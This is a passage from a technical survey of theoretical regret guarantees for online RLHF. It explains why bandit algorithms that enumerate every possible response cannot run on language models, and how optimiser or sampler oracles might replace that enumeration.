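# Online learning guarantees for RLHF when the possible responses cannot be listed

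## Online learning, RLHF and the number of possible responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. It starts from a base model that has already learned to continue text from a huge collection of documents, and usually also to imitate good answers written by people. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Offline RLHF uses a fixed dataset of comparisons that exists before training begins, while online RLHF keeps collecting comparisons of the model's current answers during training.

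Online learning is also the name of an older branch of theory about algorithms that must act while they are still learning. Its theorems bound how much such an algorithm loses while it learns. Theorists have extended these results to RLHF, but many of the algorithms in the theorems compare, weight or search every possible response, and a language model has far too many for that. Real systems have to replace those steps with ones that need less computation, and it is then unclear how much of the theorem still applies.

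### One round of the loop

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes online RLHF as a sequence of T rounds. In each round, a prompt x arrives, the current model generates two responses, and an annotator, who may be a person or a stronger model, picks the better one. The algorithm adds the pair and the choice to the data from all earlier rounds and fits an updated model to the result. Real systems work in batches. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm collects choices on 64 prompts before each update.

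Feedback usually takes the form of comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to give either one an absolute score (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*). Some of the theory assumes numerical scores instead. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) do this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, but they add that their main algorithms extend to comparisons.

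The mathematical setting is the contextual bandit, in which an algorithm receives a context in each round, picks an action and gets feedback on that action alone. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave an early analysis of RLHF in this form, with the prompt as the context and a whole response as a single action. Xie and colleagues instead treat each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model writes in one step, as an action. Foster and colleagues point out that the two views are statistically equivalent, since the text after each step is just the old text plus the new token.

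### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a hypothesis about how people make them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x,y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

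Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the winner of each pair and y_l is the loser.

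Only differences enter this formula. Add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt and all the preference probabilities stay as they were, so no number of comparisons can recover the absolute level. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this does no harm to training, because rewards that differ only in this way have the same optimal policy. (A policy is the model regarded as a rule that gives each response a probability.)

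People's preferences can run in cycles that no single scale of rewards can reproduce. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how people may choose A over B, B over C and C over A when a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators also differ from one another, and identifying the mix of preferences among them requires rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise choices are not enough. Most earlier guarantees assume Bradley-Terry or direct scores, but Wu and colleagues prove results for a more general model that gives every pair of responses its own preference probability and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

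### The objective and its optimum

Training does not simply maximise the learned reward. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a model that chases the score alone may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both as reasons for a penalty on distance from the base model π_ref. The resulting objective is the KL-regularised reward:

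J_β(π) = average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref, so a small β lets the trained model move further. Several papers write η for 1/β.

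This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and division by Z(x) makes the total come to one. Z(x) is the normalising sum, and it runs over every possible response. To check the solution, rearrange it as r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) and put that into the objective. For a single prompt the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

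β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches when π = π\*. The maximum is therefore β log Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has one good response, with reward 1, which the base model writes with probability 0.001. All other responses have reward 0, and β = 0.1. The good response has weight 0.001 × e^10, or about 22.03, and the other responses together have weight 0.999. The normalising sum is about 23.0, so the optimal policy writes the good response with probability about 0.96, up from 0.001. The same calculation applies to a group of responses with reward 1 and total probability 0.001, such as all the correct proofs of a theorem, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal reward by the same factor.

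### The coverage coefficient

Foster and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of the ratio π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. In the example, the coefficient is about 957, close to the average wait of 1,000 draws. Drawing 3,000 responses gives a 95% chance of getting at least one good one.

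If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the coefficient is at most exp(R_max/β), because the exponential factor in the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β) and Z(x) is at least 1. Z(x) is at least 1 because every exponential in its sum is at least 1. Wu and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is also at least exp(−1/β). The optimal policy can therefore produce exactly the responses that the base model can.

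No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio for a response has a second ceiling of one divided by its base probability. Which ceiling matters depends on β, as a few variations on the example show.

| Base probability of the good response | β | Normalising sum | Its probability under π\* | Coverage coefficient | exp(R_max/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.002 | 0.27% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 13% | 129 | 148 |
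| 0.001 | 0.1 | 23.0 | 96% | 957 | 22,026 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 485,166 | over 99.99% | 1,000 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 2.2% | 21,552 | 22,026 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 486 | 99.8% | 998,000 | 4.9 × 10^8 |

In the fifth row, the good response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy and β stays at 0.1, so even the optimal policy produces it only about 2% of the time. An algorithm could learn that policy exactly and still be of little use. Making the good response common requires a smaller β, which raises the coverage coefficient to nearly a million.

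Coefficients can easily become large when responses are long. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a coefficient for each token position and multiplies them to get the coefficient for the whole sequence. If the coefficient is 1.05 at each of 200 positions, the product is about 17,000.

### Regret, and why people want bounds on it

Regret is the total reward an algorithm loses over all rounds relative to a stated benchmark. For the KL-regularised objective the benchmark is π\*, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) defines regret as the sum of J_β(π\*) − J_β(π_t) over rounds t = 1 to T. In the example, π\* has value 0.1 × log 23.0, about 0.314, while the base model has value 0.001. Each round with the unchanged base model therefore adds about 0.313 to the regret, and a thousand such rounds add 313. A useful bound grows more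 slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Foster and colleagues instead require the final policy to fall short of π\* by at most some small ε. The two criteria are closely related, because a policy picked at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall equal to the total regret divided by T.

How well an algorithm performs can depend on the measure used. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, judges a learned reward only by the response it ranks first. Suppose that in the example the algorithm estimates the good response's reward as 0.8 instead of 1. The ranking is still correct, so the loss by this measure is zero. But the policy built from the estimate gives the good response a probability of 75% instead of 96%, and the KL-regularised regret is about 0.026 in every round until the estimate improves.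 Kang proves that the total loss under the ranking measure stays bounded however long the standard loop runs if, among other conditions, the best response leads all others by a fixed margin. Using this measure requires finding the top-ranked response, which itself means searching through all of them.

Such bounds are appealing partly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000, but this was an experimental result, not a theorem, and a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human annotators. Safety is the other motive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a developer could make for trusting an AI system. Its first claim is that training came close to the best possible play of the training game. Supporting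 that claim requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that training did not miss strategies with much higher reward, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get them. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants proofs that enough data and training would secure a stated property, because tests on today's models may be too weak alone and full formal verification may be out of reach. The team also acknowledges that learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only for convex problems, which have no false optima to get stuck in, and that training neural networks is not a convex problem. Even a sound regret bound concerns average reward and does not establish what the model does in the rare cases where it falls short.

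### Ten to the thousandth power

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) puts the vocabulary of GPT-2 at about 50,000 tokens, that of Llama 3 at 128,000 and that of Gemma 3 at 262,000. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card gives 201,088. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a response has 10^5 options, so there are (10^5)^200 = 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, the length of a longish paragraph. A machine that had scored 10^18 responses per second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^36.

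A theorem can be correct without accounting for how large the number of possible responses is. Wang and colleagues assume a finite set of K actions, which allows K to be 10^1000, and their main regret bound does not contain K. Yet in every round their algorithm computes the reweighted policy π_ref · exp(r/β), whose normalising sum has K terms. Bounds that depend on the logarithm of K can look harmless too, because the natural logarithm of 10^1000 is only about 2,303. Collecting that many labels is feasible, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to K would never finish.

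Foster and colleagues therefore separately count the feedback labels an algorithm needs and the samples it draws from the model, using the number of samples as a stand-in for running time. In the rare-response example, an algorithm that requests a score for everything it draws from the base model needs about 1,000 labels before it first finds the good response. With comparisons, only about one pair in 500 contains the good response, and even then it has only a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. In the other 499 pairs, the annotator chooses at random between two equally bad answers. If an algorithm could tell which responses were worth asking about, it would still have to draw about 1,000 samples, but it could discard most of them unlabelled, shifting the burden from labelling to computation.

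That is often a good trade, because feedback from people, or from slow checks such as formal proof verification, tends to be scarcer than computation, but not if it requires 10^1000 steps of computation. Foster and colleagues observe that earlier algorithms with deliberate exploration limited the data they needed either by enumerating the responses or by relying on a training problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

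## Which steps of the standard algorithms visit every response

The practice of enumerating every action comes from bandit theory, where the actions were often items on a short list, such as treatments for a patient, and looping over the whole list took very little computation. These loops perform four operations: normalising a set of weights, assigning a probability to each action, finding the highest score, and finding a small set of actions that represents all the others. We can see where each operation occurs by considering a single prompt with N possible responses, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.

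### Normalising

The exponential weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, keeps a running total of the reward that each response would have earned in all earlier rounds. In round t it draws a response with probability

p_t(y) = exp(η · Σ_{s<t} r_s(y)) / Σ_{y'} exp(η · Σ_{s<t} r_s(y')),

where η sets how strongly the algorithm favours high totals. The optimal KL-regularised policy has the same form, with the base model's probabilities as starting weights and r/β in the exponent. The denominator is a normalising sum with N terms, and since any of the N rewards may change from round to round, the algorithm has to recompute all of them.

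Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a regret of order √(T log N) against the best single response. A short proof follows the normalising sum itself:

- The sum starts at N, because every response starts with weight 1.
- In each round it grows by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8), where g is the algorithm's expected reward in that round.
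- At the end it is at least exp(ηG), the weight of the best response, where G is that response's total reward.

Taking logarithms bounds the regret by (log N)/η + ηT/8, which equals √(T log N / 2) for the best η.

With N = 10^1000 possible responses, Hedge needs about 115,000 rounds to bring the average loss down to 0.1. If the starting weights come from a base model π_ref, log N becomes log(1/π_ref(y)), where y is the best response. If the base model gives y a probability of 0.001, the number of rounds falls to about 350. However, each round requires N reward labels, because Hedge needs the reward of every response, including the N − 1 that it did not choose. It also does N steps of work per round to use them.

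### Assigning a probability to each response

EXP3 adapts Hedge to bandit feedback, where the algorithm receives only the reward r of the response it chose. After each round, it estimates the chosen response's loss, ℓ = 1 − r, as ℓ/p_t(y), where p_t(y) is the probability with which it chose that response. It estimates every other response's loss as zero, then weights each response by exp(−η · total estimated loss). Dividing by the probability makes the estimates correct on average: a response with probability 0.01 gets an estimate of 100 times its loss, but only in 1% of rounds.

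The regret is now roughly √(TN), and no algorithm can do much better if the reward of one response carries no information about the reward of another. Reducing the average loss to 0.1 would take about 10^1002 rounds. The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle than running time, because all untried responses still have weight 1 and a program could count them without listing them. But the program would draw a new random string of tokens in nearly every round, and almost all of these strings would be gibberish.

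Inverse gap weighting starts from a fitted reward function r̂. If ŷ is the response with the highest fitted reward, every other response gets probability

p(y) = 1 / (N + γ · (r̂(ŷ) − r̂(y))),

and ŷ gets whatever probability remains. A larger γ means less exploration. The algorithm has to go through all N responses to find ŷ, to compute the gaps, and to add up the probabilities so that it knows what remains.

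Foster and Rakhlin built the SquareCB algorithm around this rule in *Beyond UCB* (2020). Any regression method can supply r̂, and SquareCB inherits that method's memory and running time. SquareCB works well when the list of actions is short, and Foster and Rakhlin name Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented deployments. But with a language model, each round would need N predictions from the regression method.

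The number of labels also depends on N. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the rate as √(NT log M), where M is the number of candidate reward functions. The formula for p(y) shows why. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) recommends a γ that grows in proportion to √N, so when N is far larger than T, the N in the denominator far outweighs the gaps and the rule draws almost uniformly from all token sequences.

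### Finding the highest score

The number of labels can stop depending on N once responses share features. Suppose that a known function φ turns each response into a list of d numbers, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, ⟨θ\*, φ(y)⟩, with unknown weights θ\*. A label on one response then carries information about all responses with similar features. The linear upper confidence bound algorithm, LinUCB, fits an estimate θ̂ to past labels and picks

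y_t = the response that maximises ⟨θ̂, φ(y)⟩ + c · √(φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y)).

Here Σ is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the responses that already have labels, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The second term, the uncertainty width, is large when φ(y) points in a direction that past responses have rarely covered. The constant c is large enough that, with high probability, every true reward lies within one width of its estimate.

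The regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. If every true reward does lie within its width, then

best reward ≤ score of the best response ≤ score of the chosen response ≤ reward of the chosen response + 2 × its width.

The loss in a round is therefore at most twice the width of the chosen response, and a lemma used by Xiong and colleagues limits how many rounds can have a large width. With 10 features of total length at most 1 and λ = 1, the square root in the formula can exceed 0.5 in at most 228 rounds, whether there are four responses or 10^1000.

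The algorithm enumerates the responses to satisfy the middle inequality, which holds only if it has found the highest score among all N responses. Scoring one response takes around a hundred multiplications for d = 10, but finding the highest score by going through the list requires scoring all N.

Thompson sampling replaces the width with randomness. It draws one reward function from the posterior distribution, which gives each candidate a probability in light of the data, and picks the response that this function scores highest. With comparisons, the posterior probability of a reward function r is proportional to

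prior(r) × the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over all past pairs.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a regret bound of order √T for a version of Thompson sampling, multiplied by factors that measure how rich the function class is. They note that researchers consider Thompson sampling more tractable than methods with confidence sets. It avoids computing confidence widths, but it still has to maximize over all responses, and for neural networks it also needs an approximate posterior.

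### Finding a small set that represents all responses

Optimal design answers a different question: if an algorithm could buy only a limited number of labels, which responses should it ask about so that no response remains very uncertain? It looks for the probabilities q that minimise

max over y of φ(y)ᵀ Σ(q)⁻¹ φ(y), where Σ(q) = Σ_y q(y) φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ.

The smallest possible value is d when the features span all d dimensions, by a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. Some optimal q needs at most d(d+1)/2 different responses, so with 10 features, 55 responses can represent a list of 10^1000. A standard algorithm labels such a set in phases, discards the clearly worse responses after each phase, and has regret of order √(dT log N). But the usual way to find the 55 is to search repeatedly for the response with the largest remaining uncertainty, and each search takes a maximum over the full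 list.

| Algorithm | Operation over all N responses | Regret, up to constants and minor logarithms | Running time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Normalise | √(T log N), with all N rewards visible | Proportional to N |
| EXP3 | Assign probabilities | √(TN) | Proportional to N as usually written |
| Inverse gap weighting | Maximise, then assign probabilities | √(TN), times a factor for the reward class | N predictions |
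| LinUCB | Maximise | d√T | N scores |
| Thompson sampling | Maximise | √T, times a factor for the reward class | N scores |
| Optimal design with elimination | Represent | √(dT log N) | Repeated passes over N, once per phase |

### One round with four responses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses and an algorithm has reached the following estimates.

| Response | Estimated reward | Width | Upper score |
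|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The upper confidence rule picks response 4, which has the lowest estimate but could have a value as high as 0.8. If response 4 turns out to be bad, its confidence interval narrows and the algorithm moves on to response 3, having lost a few rounds.

If the list omits response 4, the highest score on it is 0.7, and the algorithm picks response 3. If the true rewards are 0.6 for response 3 and 0.8 for response 4, the algorithm loses at least 0.2 in every round, or 200 over a thousand rounds, however many labels it collects. The middle inequality in the chain fails because the best response has a score of 0.8 and the chosen one has 0.7. A regret bound still holds, but only against the best of the three listed responses.

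The other rules choose response 4 at quite different rates. Thompson sampling picks it about 23% of the time if the rewards have independent normal posteriors with the widths as standard deviations. Optimal design gives it 25% of the labels if the four responses have no features in common. Inverse gap weighting with γ = 20 picks it 7% of the time. The KL-regularised policy built from the estimates picks it 0.5% of the time, with β = 0.1 and a base model that assigns all four responses equal probability.

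For that last policy, leaving out response 4 lowers the sum of the exponentials only from 562 to 559 and barely changes the other probabilities. But if the true reward of response 4 is 0.8, the sum should be about 3,540 and response 4 should have a probability of 84%. We could not detect this error from the estimates for the three listed responses.

### The same operations in RLHF theory

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory of learning from preferences to general classes of functions. Its algorithm fits a preference function, which predicts the winner of any pair, and keeps a confidence set of all candidate functions that agree closely enough with this fit on past pairs. The uncertainty of a new pair is the largest disagreement about it between any two functions in the set. The algorithm adds this uncertainty to its estimates in every policy's favour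 and keeps each policy that no other policy then beats. From these it chooses the two policies with the greatest expected uncertainty between them.

For a language model with one prompt, checking a policy against all others means checking it against every response. The final step searches over pairs, and 10^1000 responses make 10^2000 ordered pairs. Neither count appears in the regret bound, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds and with the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each pair, two candidate functions can agree closely on all the earlier pairs and still disagree on that one. For linear functions of d features, it is about d times a logarithm.

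Chen and colleagues report no experiments in the main text. They call the algorithm computationally inefficient and attribute this to feedback that depends on the whole trajectory, which for a language model is the whole response. If a response's score were the sum of separate scores for each token position, one could find the best of 10^1000 responses by choosing the best of 100,000 tokens at each of 200 positions, which takes 20 million evaluations. This method does not work in general when the score depends on the whole response in other ways.

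In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Xiong and colleagues divide the work between two policies. The main policy π₁ is the exact KL-regularised optimum for the current reward estimate, which requires the normalising sum. The second policy, the "enhancer", is there to make the comparisons informative. For a batch of prompts x_i, it is the policy π₂ that maximises

Γ(π₂) = c · Σ_i ‖φ(x_i, π₂) − φ(x_i, π₁)‖, subject to β · KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) ≤ Γ(π₂),

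where φ(x, π) is the average feature vector of the responses that π gives to x, and the norm is the same width as in LinUCB, now computed from differences between the two responses in each pair. The constraint allows π₂ to move away from π₁ only as far as the expected information justifies. Evaluating the formula exactly takes an average over all responses, and the maximum ranges over all policies in the class.

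With both steps available, about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons bring the main policy within ε of the optimum, ignoring logarithms. The expression does not include the number of responses. Here γ is 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B bounds the length of the weight vector θ\*, and is unrelated to the γ in inverse gap weighting. For d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression gives about 260,000 comparisons. Raising B to 5 multiplies that by nearly 900, because a comparison between two responses of very different quality has a predictable winner and provides little information.

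In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues trained π₁ with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons by gradient descent and never computes the normalising sum. For the second policy, they used the base model in one set of runs and best-of-8 sampling in another. Best-of-8 sampling draws eight responses from π₁ and keeps the one that a reward model ranks highest.

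*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, so there may be no reward to maximise. Its main policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response, each with a KL penalty. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy again has exponential weights and a normalising sum, and each response's weight depends on its average chance of beating the responses the opponent might write. The second policy maximises how much some candidate preference function could differ from the current estimate on the new comparison, divided by how much it differs on past data.

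The guarantee requires T batches of 18T log(2TM/δ)/ε² comparisons each, where M is the number of candidate preference functions and δ is the allowed failure probability. T must be at least twice a measure of how often these functions can still produce surprises. If that measure is 10, then T = 20, and a million candidates with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require nearly 15 million comparisons. The experiments used three iterations and a training set of 60,000 prompts, so they differ from the theorem's setting in scale as well as in lacking exact computation.

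| Work | What the algorithm must compute | What the authors ran |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All policies that no other policy beats, then the most uncertain pair among them | No experiments in the main text |
| Xiong and colleagues | The exact KL-regularised optimum, then the policy most uncertain relative to it | DPO, with the base model or best-of-8 sampling as the second policy |
| Ye and colleagues | The exact Nash equilibrium, then the policy most uncertain relative to it | A gradient-based method called self-play IPO, with the winner of a four-response tournament as the second policy |

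Best-of-8 sampling and the tournament both search a handful of responses instead of all of them, but they also change the selection criterion. The theorems require the most uncertain policy, while the experiments select the response that a judge ranks highest. In the four-response example, a reward model with the current estimates would choose response 3 even if response 4 were in the pool. Ye and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that it makes the two policies differ more while keeping them fairly close. With eight samples ranked by a reward, the KL divergence is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2.

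The resulting models did improve. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the online method of Ye and colleagues won 17.7% of the time, against 9.4% for its offline counterpart. Xiong and colleagues tested offline DPO against their own method, which used the base model as its second policy. Each method received 77,000 comparisons in total. A separate reward model, standing in for human judgement, gave offline DPO an average score of 2.15 and their method 2.67. These results support collecting fresh comparisons during training, but they provide little evidence about the value of seeking uncertainty, because none of the runs did so.

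### Why theorists accept the assumption

Xiong and colleagues define an oracle that returns the exact optimal policy, and say that they omit the computational challenges "to simplify the discussion". This lets them focus on how many labels the problem requires. Foster and Rakhlin make this question precise by asking for the best worst-case performance that any algorithm can guarantee after a given number of interactions. Answering it requires an upper bound, which can be proved with a single algorithm, and a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

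Ignoring running time makes the lower bounds stronger. Chen and colleagues prove that with linear preferences, every algorithm has regret of at least order d√T on some problem. This holds even for algorithms that could search 10^1000 responses instantly, so it holds for every practical system too. The upper bounds are less useful to someone building a system. They show that a shortage of labels is not what makes the problem hard, but they leave open whether any fast algorithm can work with so few.

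The separation also lets researchers divide the work. Ye and colleagues describe their work as complementary to research on computing the equilibrium when the preference function is already known, and they ran a method from that research. This division works if a fast substitute closely approximates the exact step. Foster and colleagues count all three of these works among the enumerating methods, and cite earlier results that deliberate exploration in its most general form has no efficient implementation. They add that such methods make only superficial use of the base model. This is a serious omission, because the base model has already learned which of the 10^1000 token sequences are plausible answers.

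## Replacing the list of responses with an optimiser or a sampler

Without such a guide, no algorithm can do much better than trying responses one at a time. Suppose that one response out of N has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and each response is equally likely to be the good one. A label on a bad response rules out only that response, so an algorithm with T labels finds the good one with probability T/N. If N = 10^1000, that probability is 10^−991 after a billion labels. This needle-in-a-haystack argument holds even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power.

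The doctoral dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) develops two ways around the problem. The first assumes structure, so that a label on one response carries information about others, and replaces the list of responses with an optimiser that returns the highest-scoring response. The second weakens the benchmark, so that failing to find a rare good response no longer counts as a large loss, and replaces the list with a sampler that returns a random response.

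### An optimiser for linear scores

LinUCB uses linear rewards to keep N out of the number of labels, but it still scores all N responses in every round. Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, turn that search into an assumption. Their algorithm, SpannerIGW, has access to an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of weights θ and returns

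the response y that maximises ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩.

Such subroutines exist for some very large sets of actions. If each action pairs up the points of a network, Edmonds' matching algorithm finds the highest-scoring pairing quickly, even though the number of pairings grows exponentially. If the actions are documents in a database, hashing can find a high-scoring one without scanning the whole database.

The reward model is r(x,y) = ⟨φ(x,y), g(x)⟩, where the features φ are known and g maps the prompt x to d weights. The function g can be anything the user can fit, such as a neural network. The guarantee requires realizability, meaning that some g in the chosen class reproduces the true average rewards. Each round has five steps.

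1. Fit g to the past labels and compute the weights ĝ(x) for the new prompt.
2. Call the optimiser with ĝ(x) to get ŷ, the response with the highest estimated reward.
3. Define shrunken features φ(x,y)/√(1 + η · gap(y)), where gap(y) is the estimated reward of ŷ minus that of y, and η controls how strongly the algorithm avoids responses that look bad.
4. Find d responses whose shrunken features represent those of all the others.
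5. Let q give half its probability to ŷ and share the other half equally among the d responses. Choose y with probability q(y)/(λ + η · gap(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The last step is inverse gap weighting, but over at most d + 1 responses instead of N.

If we ignore the shrinking for now, the d responses in step 4 form a barycentric spanner, which means the features of any response are a weighted sum of the spanner's features, with weights between −C and C. Because rewards are linear in the features, if the error is at most e on each spanner response, it is at most C·d·e on any other response.

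The algorithm for finding a spanner starts with any d responses whose feature vectors are linearly independent and treats those vectors as the edges of a d-dimensional box. It swaps one response for another whenever the swap multiplies the volume of the box by more than C. Any response's feature vector is a weighted sum of the edges, and by Cramer's rule, the absolute value of each weight is the factor by which the volume would change if that response replaced the corresponding edge. Once no swap multiplies the volume by more than C, every weight is therefore between −C and C. The volume is the absolute value of a determinant, which is linear in each edge when the others stay fixed, so the optimiser can find the best replacement for a given edge with two calls, one for each sign of the determinant.

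The shrinking in step 3 complicates this search, because every response has its own divisor. The quantity to maximise is now ⟨φ,θ⟩² / (1 + η · gap), which is not linear in φ. Zhu and colleagues get around this with a line search, which works because of an identity for any number a and any positive b:

a²/b = the maximum over s of (2sa − s²b).

Here a = ⟨φ,θ⟩ and b = 1 + η · gap. For a fixed s, the right-hand side is linear in φ, so one call to the optimiser with weights 2sθ + s²ηĝ(x) maximises it. The algorithm does this for a grid of values of s and keeps the best response it finds.

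With M candidate functions g, the regret is of order d√(T log M), which is a √(poly(d)·T) rate, where poly(d) is some power of d. With 10 features and a million candidates, reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 140,000 labels, ignoring constants. An exact optimal design would reduce the regret by a factor of about √d, but computing one is NP-hard in general.

Neither the regret nor the running time depends on N, but each round makes about d³ calls to the optimiser, times squared logarithmic factors. Without those factors, that is about a thousand calls for d = 10 and 69 billion for d = 4,096, a common width for a language model's internal representation.

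Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of adding copies of one action to a list of 311. With 1,024 extra copies, the average reward of SquareCB, which spreads its exploration over the whole list, fell from about 0.124 to 0.085. SpannerIGW stayed at about 0.128, because duplicates add nothing to a spanner. On a dataset with 2.8 million product tags, a simpler variant called SpannerGreedy achieved a reward of about 0.44, compared with 0.19 for an earlier tree-based method, but took 160 milliseconds per example, about twenty times as long. A computer can still scan a list of 2.8 million items, so these results provide no evidence that an optimiser exists for the set of all token sequences.

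### Why a linear optimiser cannot maximise uncertainty

Running LinUCB would require the optimiser to maximise an upper score that is not linear in φ, because the score includes the uncertainty width √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). Suppose that d = 2, λ = 1, and all 99 past labels went to responses with features (1, 0), so that Σ = diag(100, 1). Suppose also that the current estimate is θ̂ = (0.6, 0).

| Response | Features | Estimated reward | Width | Upper score |
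|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An optimiser called with θ̂ returns A, the response with the least uncertainty. Calling it with (0.6, 1) would return B, and calling it with (0.6, −1) would return C. So the optimiser can find an uncertain response only if the algorithm already has a suitable direction to give it. There are infinitely many directions in d dimensions, and maximising a quadratic form such as φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over a general set is NP-hard.

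Approximating the maximum width is much easier. An algorithm can rescale the features so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, then call the optimiser once in each direction along each of the d axes. At least one of the 2d results has a width of at least 1/√d times the maximum. With 10 features, 20 calls guarantee about 32% of the maximum. If an optimiser is available and rewards are linear, an algorithm can therefore explore deliberately with a moderate loss of statistical efficiency.

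### What an optimiser saves without structure

These savings require the linear structure. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) study an optimiser that can instantly find the best of N options for any weighted mixture of loss functions, including those from past rounds. They assume nothing about how the losses of different options relate. The algorithm can look up any option's loss in one step, so it gets more feedback than in a bandit problem, but an adversary chooses the losses in advance.

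Without the optimiser, the total time to reach a small average regret is proportional to N. Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that uses the optimiser to reach an average regret of ε in time of order √N/ε², up to logarithms. They also prove that, even with the optimiser, no algorithm can get the average regret below 1/2 in less than order √N time. For N = 10^1000, the optimiser reduces the time from 10^1000 steps to 10^500.

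A simple construction shows why the optimiser helps so little. It has N = 10,000 options in √N = 100 groups of 100, with one good option hidden in each group. In round t, the good options in groups t to 100 have loss 0 and all other options have loss 1, so the good option in group 100 always has loss 0. After round t, the good options in groups t to 100 all have a total loss of 0, and the optimiser may return any of them. If it returns the one from group t, that option has loss 1 in every later round. An algorithm that plays the returned option therefore has loss 1 every time. It can do better only by checking the √N options in a later group one by one.

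The rewards in RLHF do not normally change in this way, so the theorem does not apply directly. With a fixed reward, random prompts and full feedback, an algorithm with an optimiser could learn from a number of examples proportional to log N. But RLHF provides feedback only on the responses that the algorithm chose, so the needle-in-a-haystack argument applies again. An optimiser run on past labels cannot find a good response if those labels contain no information about it.

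### Whether decoding is an optimiser

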